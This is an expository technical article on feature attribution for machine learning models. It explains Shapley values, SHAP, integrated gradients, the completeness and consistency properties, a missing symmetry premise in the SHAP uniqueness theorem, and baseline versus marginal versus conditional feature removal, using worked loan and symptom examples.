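# Shapley-value and gradient-based feature attribution: how the methods fit together and what they can be asked to explain

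## What goes into a feature attribution, and what comes out?

Feature attribution methods explain the output of a machine learning model by giving each of its inputs, or features, a score for its part in some number the model produces. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the entries on a credit application. Scores usually have a sign, which shows whether a feature counts towards the result or against it. For images, researchers often arrange the scores in the shape of the picture, with red where a pixel raises the output and blue where it lowers it, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes.

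People want such scores because current models are so large. In a small linear model, a reader can see each feature's role in its coefficient, but a deep network or a large collection of decision trees performs too many operations for anyone to learn much from its parameters (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*). The paper also mentions legal demand from the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under which lenders explain refusals to applicants in adverse action notices. Developers use the scores for debugging, and a doctor might use them to see which part of a scan led to a model's recommendation.

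Most of the methods discussed here come from two lines of work. The first uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a group's earnings among its members by averaging what each member adds. A central paper in this line, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), introduced SHAP, a way of applying Shapley values to predictions. The second line uses derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as a feature changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), a central paper in this line, introduced integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a straight line between two inputs.

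Attribution methods can also score things other than features. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups feature attribution with data attribution, which scores the training examples behind an output, and component attribution, which scores internal parts of the model such as single neurons. It presents the three as problems of the same form that differ only in what gets a score.

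### The explicand and the target

The explicand is the particular input whose result someone wants to explain, such as one applicant, photograph or sentence. Specifying the explicand is easier than specifying which number to explain, because many models return more than one.

An image classifier with a thousand classes returns a thousand probabilities for each photograph, and the same patch of fur may raise the probability of "cat" and lower the probability of "truck". The patch's contribution is therefore defined only with respect to a particular output. Ancona and colleagues write the network's output as a list, S₁(x) to S_C(x), and define an attribution for one chosen entry c, which in classification is usually the entry for the correct class.

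*Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines the number to be explained separately from the model. The model f may return a probability, a list of probabilities or a long vector with no obvious meaning. The explanation target function γ takes an input and returns a single real number computed from the model's behaviour. An attribution method is then a map φ(γ, xᵉ), where xᵉ is the explicand. It returns a list with one score per feature, and φₖ(γ, xᵉ) is the score of feature k. The method depends on the model only through γ, so a method built for class probabilities works unchanged on any other number that meets its technical requirements, such as the model's error on one example or the similarity between two images.

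Their first example is the predicted probability of the predicted class. The target function is

γ(x) = f_c(x), with c = argmaxⱼ fⱼ(xᵉ).

The index c depends on xᵉ, not on x, so one finds the top class at the explicand and keeps it fixed while the input varies. This matters because attribution methods often evaluate or differentiate the target at other inputs. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and masking the ears changes them to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With the class fixed at "cat", the target falls from 0.7 to 0.2, which shows that the ears matter. If one looked up the top class again at the masked image, the target would be 0.7 both times and the ears would seem to contribute nothing, even though masking them changed the top class from cat to dog. This second target is also legitimate, since it measures the model's confidence in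 whichever class comes top, but it is a poor guide to why the model chose "cat".

The plain gradient, Lin and colleagues' second example, is the simplest method that fits this notation. It returns the derivative of γ with respect to each feature, evaluated at the explicand. It needs only γ and xᵉ.

### The reference

Most other methods need a third ingredient, an input to compare with the explicand. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as explaining the prediction at an input relative to a baseline input. They argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they at least implicitly consider what would have happened without that cause. The baseline, also called the reference, can also be a distribution of inputs over which the method averages. In SHAP, for example, the scores account for the difference between the actual prediction and the one expected if no feature were known.

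Scores for linear models involve this comparison even when nobody mentions it. If f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, a natural score for feature i is βᵢxᵢ, the amount that its term adds. Chen and colleagues observe that this score compares the feature's value with zero, which is often arbitrary. In their example, a linear model uses height, weight and gender to make a prediction for a man. Gender gets a score of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1 and the coefficient changes to match. The model makes the same predictions in both cases, and the scores differ only because zero has a different meaning.

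A feature's contribution relative to a reference is also different from the model's sensitivity to small changes in that feature. Ancona and colleagues consider a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so someone deciding where to put the next dollar gains more from the second investment. Explaining where the capital came from requires a comparison with a reference, such as investing nothing. If the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000, which reverses the ranking given by the derivatives.

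There is less agreement about what makes a good reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input for which the prediction is neutral, and think that most deep networks have a natural one, such as a black image in object recognition. Chen and colleagues are less sure that a neutral, uninformative input always exists. The choice affects the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the model x₁·x₂ at the explicand (1,1). Integrated gradients gives different scores there for two references, and each result is correct for its own reference. Against (0,0), both features have changed, and the credit is divided between them. Against (1,0), only x₂ has changed, and it gets all the credit.

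### Kinds of score and kinds of method

The scores described so far are local, meaning that they explain the result for one explicand. Global scores describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. In a linear model, the coefficient βᵢ is a common global score and βᵢxᵢ is a local one. For models in general, *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a local analysis of the prediction at one point from two global analyses, one of how much the predictions vary and one of how well the model performs. Some global scores are averages of local ones. In older work, Ancona and colleagues use the terms differently, with "local" meaning the effect of a tiny change to the input and "global" meaning the effect measured against a baseline.

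Methods also differ in how they probe the target. Removal-based methods make some features absent and record how the target changes. Occlusion, a simple version, slides a grey patch across an image and tracks the probability of the correct class. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 existing removal-based methods and shows that three choices specify each one: how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarizes the results. These methods need only the ability to run the model, but the number of runs grows with the number of features. Ancona and colleagues cite a case that took hours for one image.

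Gradient-based methods use derivatives of the target with respect to the features. In a neural network, one forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all features, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of features. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 such calculations. The target must be differentiable, so these methods can't be applied directly to decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. If a target can be both evaluated and differentiated, as in the work of Lin and colleagues, either kind of method applies without modification.

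### Completeness

Many methods of both kinds aim at a common property. Write xʳ for the reference. A method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the difference between the target at the explicand and the target at the reference:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = γ(xᵉ) − γ(xʳ).

Game theorists call this property efficiency, Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and researchers working on the DeepLIFT method call it summation to delta. When the reference is a distribution, the average of the target over that distribution usually replaces γ(xʳ).

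Completeness gives the scores a unit. If a model sets an insurance premium 200 dollars above the premium at the reference, complete scores divide up those 200 dollars, and a score of 50 means 50 dollars. Sundararajan and colleagues regard completeness as a check that the accounting is reasonably comprehensive. They consider it clearly desirable when people use the model's output as a quantity, as with their example of premiums computed from credit features. It matters less when the output is only used to pick a top label. The plain gradient is not complete in general. In the investment model, its scores sum to 11.05, while the capital differs from the reference by 115,000 dollars.

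Completeness is still a weak condition. It fixes the sum of the attributions but not how the difference is divided among the features, so a rule that gave the whole difference to the first feature would satisfy it.

### A small loan model

A model with three features is enough to show what remains to be decided. Suppose a lender predicts whether an applicant will repay. Let x₁ be 1 if the applicant has banked with the lender for years, x₂ be 1 if the applicant has no other debts, and x₃ be 1 if the applicant has a steady income, with 0 otherwise. The model first computes

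z = x₁ + 4·x₃ + 3·x₂·x₃

and then turns z into a probability p of repayment. The quantity z is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so that z = 0 means even odds and larger values mean a safer loan. Take z as the target. The explicand is an applicant with all three advantages, (1,1,1), and the reference is an applicant with none, (0,0,0). The target is 8 at the explicand, a probability of about 0.9997, and 0 at the reference. Complete scores must therefore sum to 8.

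We can see where the 8 points come from by evaluating the model on every combination of present and absent features. Present features take their values from the explicand and absent ones from the reference, which Chen and colleagues describe as one straightforward way to remove features. For instance, with features 1 and 3 present, the input is (1,0,1) and z is 1 + 4 + 0 = 5.

| Features present | Input | z |
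|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | 0 |
| {1} | (1,0,0) | 1 |
| {2} | (0,1,0) | 0 |
| {3} | (0,0,1) | 4 |
| {1,2} | (1,1,0) | 1 |
| {1,3} | (1,0,1) | 5 |
| {2,3} | (0,1,1) | 7 |
| {1,2,3} | (1,1,1) | 8 |

Adding the first feature raises z by 1 whatever else is present, from 0 to 1, from 4 to 5 or from 7 to 8, so 1 seems the only reasonable score for it. Steady income alone adds 4 points and freedom from debt alone adds nothing, but together they add 7, which is 3 more than the sum of their separate effects.

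Those 3 points are an interaction, a part of the target that depends on several features jointly. Fumagalli and colleagues measure interactions with the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory. It is a group's value minus everything that the smaller groups within it account for. For features 2 and 3, the dividend is 7 − 0 − 4 = 3. The single features have dividends of 1, 0 and 4, every remaining group has a dividend of zero, and the dividends add up to the 8 points.

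Two obvious scoring rules mishandle the interaction. The first removes each feature in turn from the full applicant, which lowers z by 1, 3 and 7. These sum to 11 because removing either of the two interacting features loses the 3 joint points, so the rule counts them twice. The plain gradient at the explicand also gives 1, 3 and 7 here. The second rule adds each feature by itself to the reference. The gains are 1, 0 and 4, which sum to 5 and leave out the joint points.

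One way to share the 3 joint points is to give them all to freedom from debt, because the applicant's income earns 4 points by itself and having no debts then adds 3. The scores would be 1, 3 and 4. One could also give them all to income, because an applicant with no debts and no income would gain all 7 points by adding income. That gives 1, 0 and 7. An equal split gives 1, 1.5 and 5.5, and reflects the fact that neither feature produces the joint points without the other. One could also leave the points undivided and report a separate score for the pair, but d features have 2ᵈ possible groups, so the explanation soon becomes unreadable as d grows. Each of the three divisions sums to 8, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one over another.

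## What do additive attribution methods share, and why do they lead to the Shapley value?

Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the 3 joint points in the loan model. The best-known argument for an equal split comes from the SHAP paper, in which Lundberg and Lee describe a form that many attribution methods share and then look for properties that only one such method can satisfy. Their answer is the Shapley value, which gives the loan applicant's features scores of 1, 1.5 and 5.5. The argument depends on a premise that the paper wrongly treats as redundant. It also requires first deciding what happens to the target when a feature is absent.

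### The explanation model

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model in its own right, simple enough for a person to read. This explanation model, g, takes a list of switches z′ as its input, one for each feature. A switch is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. (The switches have nothing to do with the log-odds z of the loan model.) The explanation model is linear in the switches:

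g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_d z′_d.

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, and φ₀ is the base value, which g returns when every switch is off.

A mapping h turns each setting of the switches into an input for the original model. In the loan model, h takes the values of absent features from the reference. One switch can also control many raw features. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) divides a 256-by-256-pixel image into four squares, each with a switch that either keeps its pixels or turns them black. The explanation then has four scores instead of 65,536.

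The value function v(S) gives the target's value when only the features in the set S are present. The eight values of z in the previous section's table define one such function. No additive g can reproduce that table. To match it for no features, for feature 2 alone and for feature 3 alone, g needs φ₀ = 0, φ₂ = 0 and φ₃ = 4. It then returns 4 when features 2 and 3 are both present, but the table gives 7. Any additive explanation of this model must therefore be wrong for at least one subset of features, and the methods differ in the errors they make.

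### Six methods of this form

Lundberg and Lee fit six earlier methods into this form. The first, LIME, switches parts of the explicand on and off, records the model's outputs and fits g to them by least-squares regression. A local kernel weights the samples, and a penalty keeps g simple. For text, each switch marks a word as present or absent. For images, each switch controls a superpixel, a patch of adjacent pixels that takes the average of the neighbouring pixels when the switch is off.

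DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, compares the explicand with a reference that the user chooses. A feature takes its value in the explicand when its switch is on and its reference value when the switch is off. The scores satisfy completeness, so φ₀ is the output at the reference. Layer-wise relevance propagation fits the additive form in the same way, because it is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference activations of all neurons set to zero. Both methods compute their scores by passing quantities backwards through the network.

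The remaining three methods already used Shapley values. Shapley regression values, a method for linear models with correlated features, require training a separate model on every subset of features, so a feature is absent when the model was trained without it. Shapley sampling values avoid this retraining by filling in absent features from training examples and averaging the results, and they compute only a sample of the necessary differences. Quantitative input influence is a broader framework that includes a nearly identical sampling scheme, proposed independently.

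The common form constrains the scores very little. Any list of d + 1 numbers defines an explanation model, so the plain gradient or even random numbers would qualify. In the loan model, (1, 3, 4), (1, 0, 7) and (8, 0, 0) all have the right form. DeepLIFT qualifies if we label its scores φᵢ and the output at the reference φ₀, although it doesn't compare g with the model on any subset between the empty set and the full set of features. The six methods mainly share an output format. Any reason to prefer one set of scores must come from the properties that Lundberg and Lee add.

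### Three properties

The first property, local accuracy, requires the explanation model to return the actual value of the target when the switches are set as they are for the explicand. This is completeness, provided that φ₀ is v(∅), the value with all features absent. Van Batenburg includes this condition in the property, and the argument fails without it, because a method could then set φ₀ to the full prediction, give every feature a score of zero, and still satisfy all three properties.

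Missingness, the second property, requires a score of zero for any feature whose switch is already off at the explicand. If a model takes a document as a list of words, for example, a word that isn't in the document scores zero. All six methods satisfy this condition. It doesn't affect the loan applicant's scores, because all three switches are on. Missingness differs from game theory's dummy or null player axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature the model doesn't use.

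Consistency compares two models. Suppose that v and v′ are their value functions and that, for every subset S without feature i,

v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

If feature i adds at least as much to every subset in a second model as in the first, consistency requires its score to be at least as high in the second. For example, if the lender raises the coefficient of x₂·x₃ from 3 to 5, features 2 and 3 add more to some subsets and no less to the others, so neither score may fall.

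Applying the condition in both directions shows that if a feature adds the same amount to every subset in two models, it must have the same score in both, however much the models otherwise differ. Van Batenburg credits this observation to the economist H. Peyton Young.

### Calculating the Shapley value

The Shapley value uses exactly this information about each feature. It starts with no features, adds them one at a time, and credits each with the change in the target that adding it causes. The credit may depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all orders, counting each equally.

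There are six orders in the loan model.

| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Each row sums to 8, and so does the average. The two unequal divisions from the previous section, (1, 3, 4) and (1, 0, 7), are rows in the table.

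The number of orders grows very fast, but many of them repeat the same comparison. What feature i adds depends only on which features came before it, so one can group the orders by that set:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first factorial counts the ways to arrange the features before i, the second counts the ways to arrange those after it, and d! is the total number of orders. With three features, the weight is 1/3 if S is empty, 1/6 if it has one member and 1/3 if it has two. For income, the formula gives

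4/3 + 4/6 + 7/6 + 7/3 = 5.5.

The Harsanyi dividends from the previous section give the same scores, because the Shapley value divides each group's dividend equally among its members. Income's score is its own 4 points plus half of the 3 joint points.

### The uniqueness theorem and its missing premise

Lundberg and Lee's first theorem is that the Shapley values are the only scores that have the additive form and satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They derive it from a theorem Young published in 1985. In van Batenburg's restatement of Young's theorem, the Shapley value is the only way to divide a game's total that is efficient, strongly monotonic and symmetric. Efficiency corresponds to local accuracy, and strong monotonicity to consistency. Symmetry requires two players to get the same score if each adds as much as the other to every subset that contains neither.

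These conditions are enough to determine every score in the loan model. Freedom from debt (feature 2) adds 3 points if income (feature 3) is present and nothing otherwise. It does the same in the smaller model 3·x₂·x₃, so by consistency it has the same score in both. Feature 1 never adds anything in the smaller model, so it has the same score there as in a model that always returns 0. In that model, three interchangeable features share a total of 0, so each scores 0. Features 2 and 3 are interchangeable in the smaller model, so symmetry gives each of them half of the 3 points. Feature 2 therefore scores 1.5 in the loan model too. Feature 1 always adds 1 point in the loan model, as it does in the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where three interchangeable features share 3 points, so its score is 1. Local accuracy then leaves 8 − 1 − 1.5 = 5.5 for income.

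The argument uses symmetry at every step, but Lundberg and Lee leave it out of their theorem because they mistakenly believe that consistency implies it. A counterexample is the method that always adds the features in the order 1, 3, 2 and credits each with what it adds at its turn. It gives the loan applicant's features scores of 1, 3 and 4. Its scores sum to the right total for every model. The method is also consistent, because if a change in the model makes a feature add at least as much to every subset as before, the feature also adds at least as much at its turn.

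*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) uses a counterexample of this kind. Its model is the product x₁·x₂·x₃, and all three features equal 1 in the case being explained but are almost always 0 in the background data. Adding the features in a fixed order gives nearly all the credit to the last one, while the Shapley value gives each about a third. Van Batenburg proves the same point with two features that are worth 1 separately and 3 together. A fixed order gives them 2 and 1, although they are interchangeable. He traces the error to a step in the original proof that swaps two features, which is valid only if symmetry already holds.

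Fisher generalises the counterexample in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*. A weighted average over the orders satisfies the conditions of the theorem for any non-negative weights that sum to 1. Fisher leaves open whether every solution has this form, but some do not. Suppose a method adds 5 to the Shapley value of feature 1 and subtracts 5 from that of feature 2 for every model in which both are present. The total and every comparison between models stay the same, but a feature that the model ignores can now have a score of 5.

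The correction weakens Lundberg and Lee's conclusion that any additive method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. With symmetry restored to the theorem, such a method might satisfy both properties but treat features unequally.

There can be good reasons to treat features unequally. Fisher imagines an analyst who estimates the probability that a health worker has COVID-19. The estimate is 0.10 with no information and 0.98 after the analyst learns that the worker has no dry cough, has a fever and has tested positive on a nasal swab. The fever adds 0.10 in every order where it comes before the swab, but only 0.03 or 0.05 if it comes after, because the swab has already brought the estimate close to 1. The Shapley value for fever is about 0.07. People usually check for fever before they take a swab, and averaging over only the orders where the swab comes last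 gives 0.10. Symmetry seems a sensible default when nobody knows anything about the order or the causal relations among the features, but it is harder to defend when that information is available.

van Batenburg's corrected theorem restricts both symmetry and consistency to the features that are present in the explicand. Without the restriction, symmetry can conflict with missingness. If feature 1 is present, feature 2 is absent and the two are interchangeable, missingness gives feature 2 a score of zero and symmetry then gives feature 1 zero as well, even if the model's output has changed. The formula in Lundberg and Lee's theorem also contains a misprint in its weights, which Fisher reports that they acknowledge in their errata. The formula given above is the correct one for an explicand with all its features present.

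### A score that breaks consistency

Consistency is the least familiar of the properties, and some widely used scores for decision trees violate it. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small trees that predict a patient's risk from fever and cough. Model A returns 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 10 to A's output whenever the patient has a cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average output is 20 for A and 25 for B. The explicand is a patient with both symptoms, for whom A returns 80 and B returns 90.

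The Saabas method, an earlier way to explain a tree's individual predictions, follows the patient's path from the root to a leaf. At each split, it credits the feature with the change in the average output. Model A splits on fever first. The average rises from 20 to 40 among patients with a fever and then to 80 among those who also have a cough, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. Model B splits on cough first, and the average rises from 25 to 50 and then to 90, so cough gets only 25 and fever gets 40.

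Cough's score falls from 40 in model A to 25 in model B, although cough matters more in model B. Cough adds 20 in model A and 25 in model B when it is taken first, and 40 and 45 when it is taken after fever. The Shapley value averages the two figures for each model, so cough's score rises from 30 to 35, while fever's stays at 30.

A fixed order satisfies consistency, as the previous counterexamples showed. In this example, the Saabas method also uses a single order for each prediction, but it takes that order from the tree, and the order changed when the model changed. Its scores therefore depend partly on the order of the tree's splits.

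Gain and split count, two common measures of a feature's importance across a whole dataset, have the same fault. Gain is the reduction in error due to all the splits on a feature, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, compute as a change in mean squared error. Split count is the number of splits that use the feature. With the outputs above, the gain for cough falls from 800 in model A to 625 in model B, and its split count falls too. A more influential feature can therefore get a lower score, which matters to anyone who uses these scores to rank features. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the increase in error, correctly ranks cough above fever in model B.

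Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide the 60-point difference between the patient's risk and the average risk in model A among its two features, fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley value. This is modest evidence for the method. Fever and cough play identical roles in model A, so the survey tested whether people find symmetry natural. It did not test consistency, which requires comparing two models.

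In the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee reported two similar surveys, with 30 and 52 participants. One concerned three men whose joint earnings depended on the best score among them. They got 5, 4 and 0 questions right and earned 5 dollars. The Shapley value gives them 3, 2 and 0 dollars, because the first two could each have secured 4 dollars and only the first could have added the fifth. Participants' most common answers were closer to the Shapley values than to the attributions from LIME or DeepLIFT. However, both problems were small enough for participants to understand completely, which is rarely true of a real model.

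### Shapley values from a weighted regression

LIME and the Shapley value seem to have little in common as calculations, since one fits a line and the other averages over orders. Lundberg and Lee's second theorem connects them. A regression of LIME's kind returns exactly the Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty, uses squared error and gives a setting of the switches with k features present the weight

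π(k) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ],

where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of size k. This weighting is the Shapley kernel. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = d, which forces g to match the target exactly when no features are present and when all are. In practice, one imposes these two conditions as constraints and fits the rest.

With three features, a single feature has weight 2/(3 · 1 · 2) = 1/3 and a pair has weight 2/(3 · 2 · 1) = 1/3, so all six intermediate subsets count equally. In the loan model, the regression minimises the sum of the squared differences between g and the table, subject to φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ = 8.

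The constraint makes this easy to solve by hand. When features 1 and 3 are present, g returns φ₁ + φ₃, which equals 8 − φ₂. The table has 5, so the squared error is (3 − φ₂)². When only feature 2 is present, the table has 0 and the squared error is φ₂². After the other pairs are rewritten in the same way, these are the only two errors that involve φ₂, and their sum is smallest at the midpoint of 0 and 3, which is 1.5. The two errors for income are (φ₃ − 4)² and (φ₃ − 7)², so φ₃ is 5.5. Both errors for feature 1 are zero when φ₁ is 1. The three values add up to 8, so they satisfy the constraint without adjustment.

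Each midpoint is the average of what a feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last. Lundberg and Lee give a similar intuition for the general theorem, which is that the Shapley value is a kind of average, and an average is the best least-squares estimate for a set of numbers. The fitted g is still 1.5 points too high for four of the six intermediate subsets, those with exactly one of features 2 and 3, because that feature's attribution includes half of a bonus that requires both.

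Other weights would give different scores. If we keep the constraints but double the weight of the pairs, because they are closer to the full explicand, the scores become 2/3, 5/3 and 17/3. Feature 1 gets less than 1, although it adds exactly 1 to every subset. This violates consistency, because the same regression would give it 1 in the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃. LIME chooses its kernel by rules of thumb and does not impose the constraints, so its scores generally don't sum to the right total.

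With more features, the Shapley kernel gives the most weight to subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With four features, for example, subsets of size 1 and 3 have weight 1/4 and those of size 2 have weight 1/8. Lundberg and Lee proved their theorem for up to 10 features and checked it on thousands of random models with more than 10. Van Batenburg gives a full proof and notes that game theorists already knew the Shapley value as the solution to a minimisation problem.

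KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of the 2ᵈ subsets and estimates all the scores in a single regression. A regression on all the subsets would give the exact Shapley values, but sampling adds some error. Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and another that used only 3 of 100, repeating each estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than the Shapley sampling values method to reach similar accuracy, while LIME's scores could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

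Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP, another shortcut, loses the guarantees altogether. It calculates Shapley values for small parts of a neural network and combines them layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the scores can then depend on the order in which the network multiplies its inputs. They use the product x₁·x₂·x₃, where all features are 1 in the explicand and 0 in the reference. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, the last step splits the credit equally between that result and x₃, so feature 3 gets 1/2 and features 1 and 2 get 1/4 each. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, feature 1 gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. The function is the same in both cases, and its Shapley values are 1/3 each.

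### The theorem needs a value function

Even with symmetry included, the theorem takes a value function as given. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge this when they limit their result to a given mapping from switches to inputs. To define SHAP values, they choose the model's expected output given the values of the present features. The theorem does not justify that choice, since it holds equally for any other value function.

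Sundararajan and Najmi's main objection is that people cite the uniqueness theorem as a reason to trust one particular set of scores when it is compatible with many. They list ways researchers have applied the Shapley value to models, such as retraining for each subset, averaging over data and substituting a fixed reference. They describe this variety as "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless" because the results can differ so much. They don't dispute that the axioms hold for each value function.

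In the loan model, changing the reference changes the Shapley values. The reference so far has been an applicant with no advantages. If the lender instead compares the explicand with an applicant whose only advantage is being free of debt, x₂ is the same for both, and the Shapley values are 1, 0 and 7. If the reference applicant has only a steady income, the values are 1, 3 and 0, which sum to 4 because the reference already has 4 points. Each set of scores is the unique Shapley solution for its own value function.

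Even a linear model needs this choice. Take f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and assume that the features are independent, with absent features averaged over the data. The score of feature i is then wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where E[xᵢ] is the feature's average. Lundberg and Lee's corollary for linear models gives these scores but states the base value as b, which is an error unless the terms wⱼE[xⱼ] happen to sum to zero. The correct base value is

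φ₀ = b + w₁E[x₁] + … + w_d E[x_d],

the model's average prediction. Suppose the loan model were just x₁ + 4·x₃ and half of all applicants had each advantage. An applicant with both would have a prediction of 5 and scores of 0.5 and 2. The average prediction of 2.5 supplies the rest. With b = 0 as the base value, the explanation would add up to only 2.5 and would violate local accuracy.

The linear formula also shows that consistency applies to the value function and can fail for the model itself, so a feature can have more influence on a model and still get a lower score. Sundararajan and Najmi compare √x + y with x + y, where x is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability and independent of y. The second model is steeper in x over this range. But at x = 2, the score of x is about 0.032 in the first model and zero in the second, because 2 is exactly the average of x. Making the model more sensitive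 to x also changed the average with which the method compares the explicand.

Sundararajan and Najmi respond by stating the axioms for the model f and a fixed reference, borrowing results from the economics of cost sharing. Completeness, linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and independence from units of measurement still leave many possible methods. They add demand monotonicity, which requires that if the model never decreases in a feature, raising the feature's value in the explicand must not lower that feature's score. This condition and some technical ones leave only the Shapley value calculated against the reference, which they call Baseline Shapley.

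Proportionality is an alternative final condition that applies when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. It requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies all the conditions. Both results assume the reference has already been chosen.

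## What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both compare the explicand with a fixed reference, which is only one way to represent a feature's absence. Most models can't run on part of an input, so a method that removes a feature has to put something in its place. Researchers mainly use three rules for choosing the replacement, and the rules can give different scores for the same model and explicand.

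### Three removal rules

Let S be the set of features that are present and S̄ the set of those that are absent. Baseline removal takes the absent values from one reference:

v(S) = γ(xᵉ_S, xʳ_S̄).

Marginal removal takes them from an input X drawn at random from the data, ignores the values of the present features when it does so, and averages the results:

v(S) = E[γ(xᵉ_S, X_S̄)].

Conditional removal averages only over inputs that match the explicand on the present features:

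v(S) = E[γ(X) | X_S = xᵉ_S].

Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, and we want to explain its prediction for a house with 300 square metres and nine rooms. Baseline removal replaces the number of rooms with a reference value, such as four. Marginal removal uses the room counts of all houses in the data, so it also runs the model on 300-square-metre houses with one room. Conditional removal uses only the room counts of 300-square-metre houses.

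Marginal removal is baseline removal averaged over many references, so its Shapley values are the averages of the Shapley values for the individual references. Some authors call marginal removal interventional or off-manifold, and conditional removal observational or on-manifold. The data manifold is the part of the input space where real data lie.

There are many other rules. Covert and colleagues catalogue methods that blur an image, extend neighbouring pixels or train a separate model for each subset. Quantitative input influence draws each absent feature independently of the others, which Sundararajan and Najmi show is different from marginal removal. Take the model x₁·x₂ and data in which both features are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 over the data but 0.25 with independent draws. The scores for the explicand (1,1) therefore sum to 0.5 under marginal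 removal and 0.75 under independent draws.

### A feature recorded twice

The disagreement between marginal and conditional removal is easiest to see when a dataset contains the same feature twice, as in an example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. In a version of their example with a mean of zero, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The feature x₁ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. The explicand is (1, 1).

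| Features present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The rules differ only when feature 2 is present alone. Marginal removal then averages x₁ over all the data, which gives 0. Conditional removal averages x₁ over the cases where x₂ is 1, which gives 1 because x₁ is 1 in all of them. Conditional removal therefore gives feature 2 half the credit, although the model never uses it. Baseline removal with the reference (0,0) gives the same scores as marginal removal.

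Like consistency, the dummy axiom can hold for the value function and fail for the model, because adding feature 2 changes the conditional value function.

### The case for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal with the theory of causal inference, which distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. They separate the true features of an object from the numbers that someone enters into the program. The entered numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the true features, and a person can change one of them and leave the others alone. Writing do(·) for setting a value and Y for the output, they obtain

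E[Y | do(X_S = xᵉ_S)] = E[γ(xᵉ_S, X_S̄)],

which is marginal removal. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP values with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation that assumes independent features. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was the right quantity from the start, and that efforts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately are a mistake.

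They also test both rules on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements of human activity, and find much smaller errors for marginal removal. This result adds little to the argument because they measure error against the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is already the marginal Shapley value of a linear model.

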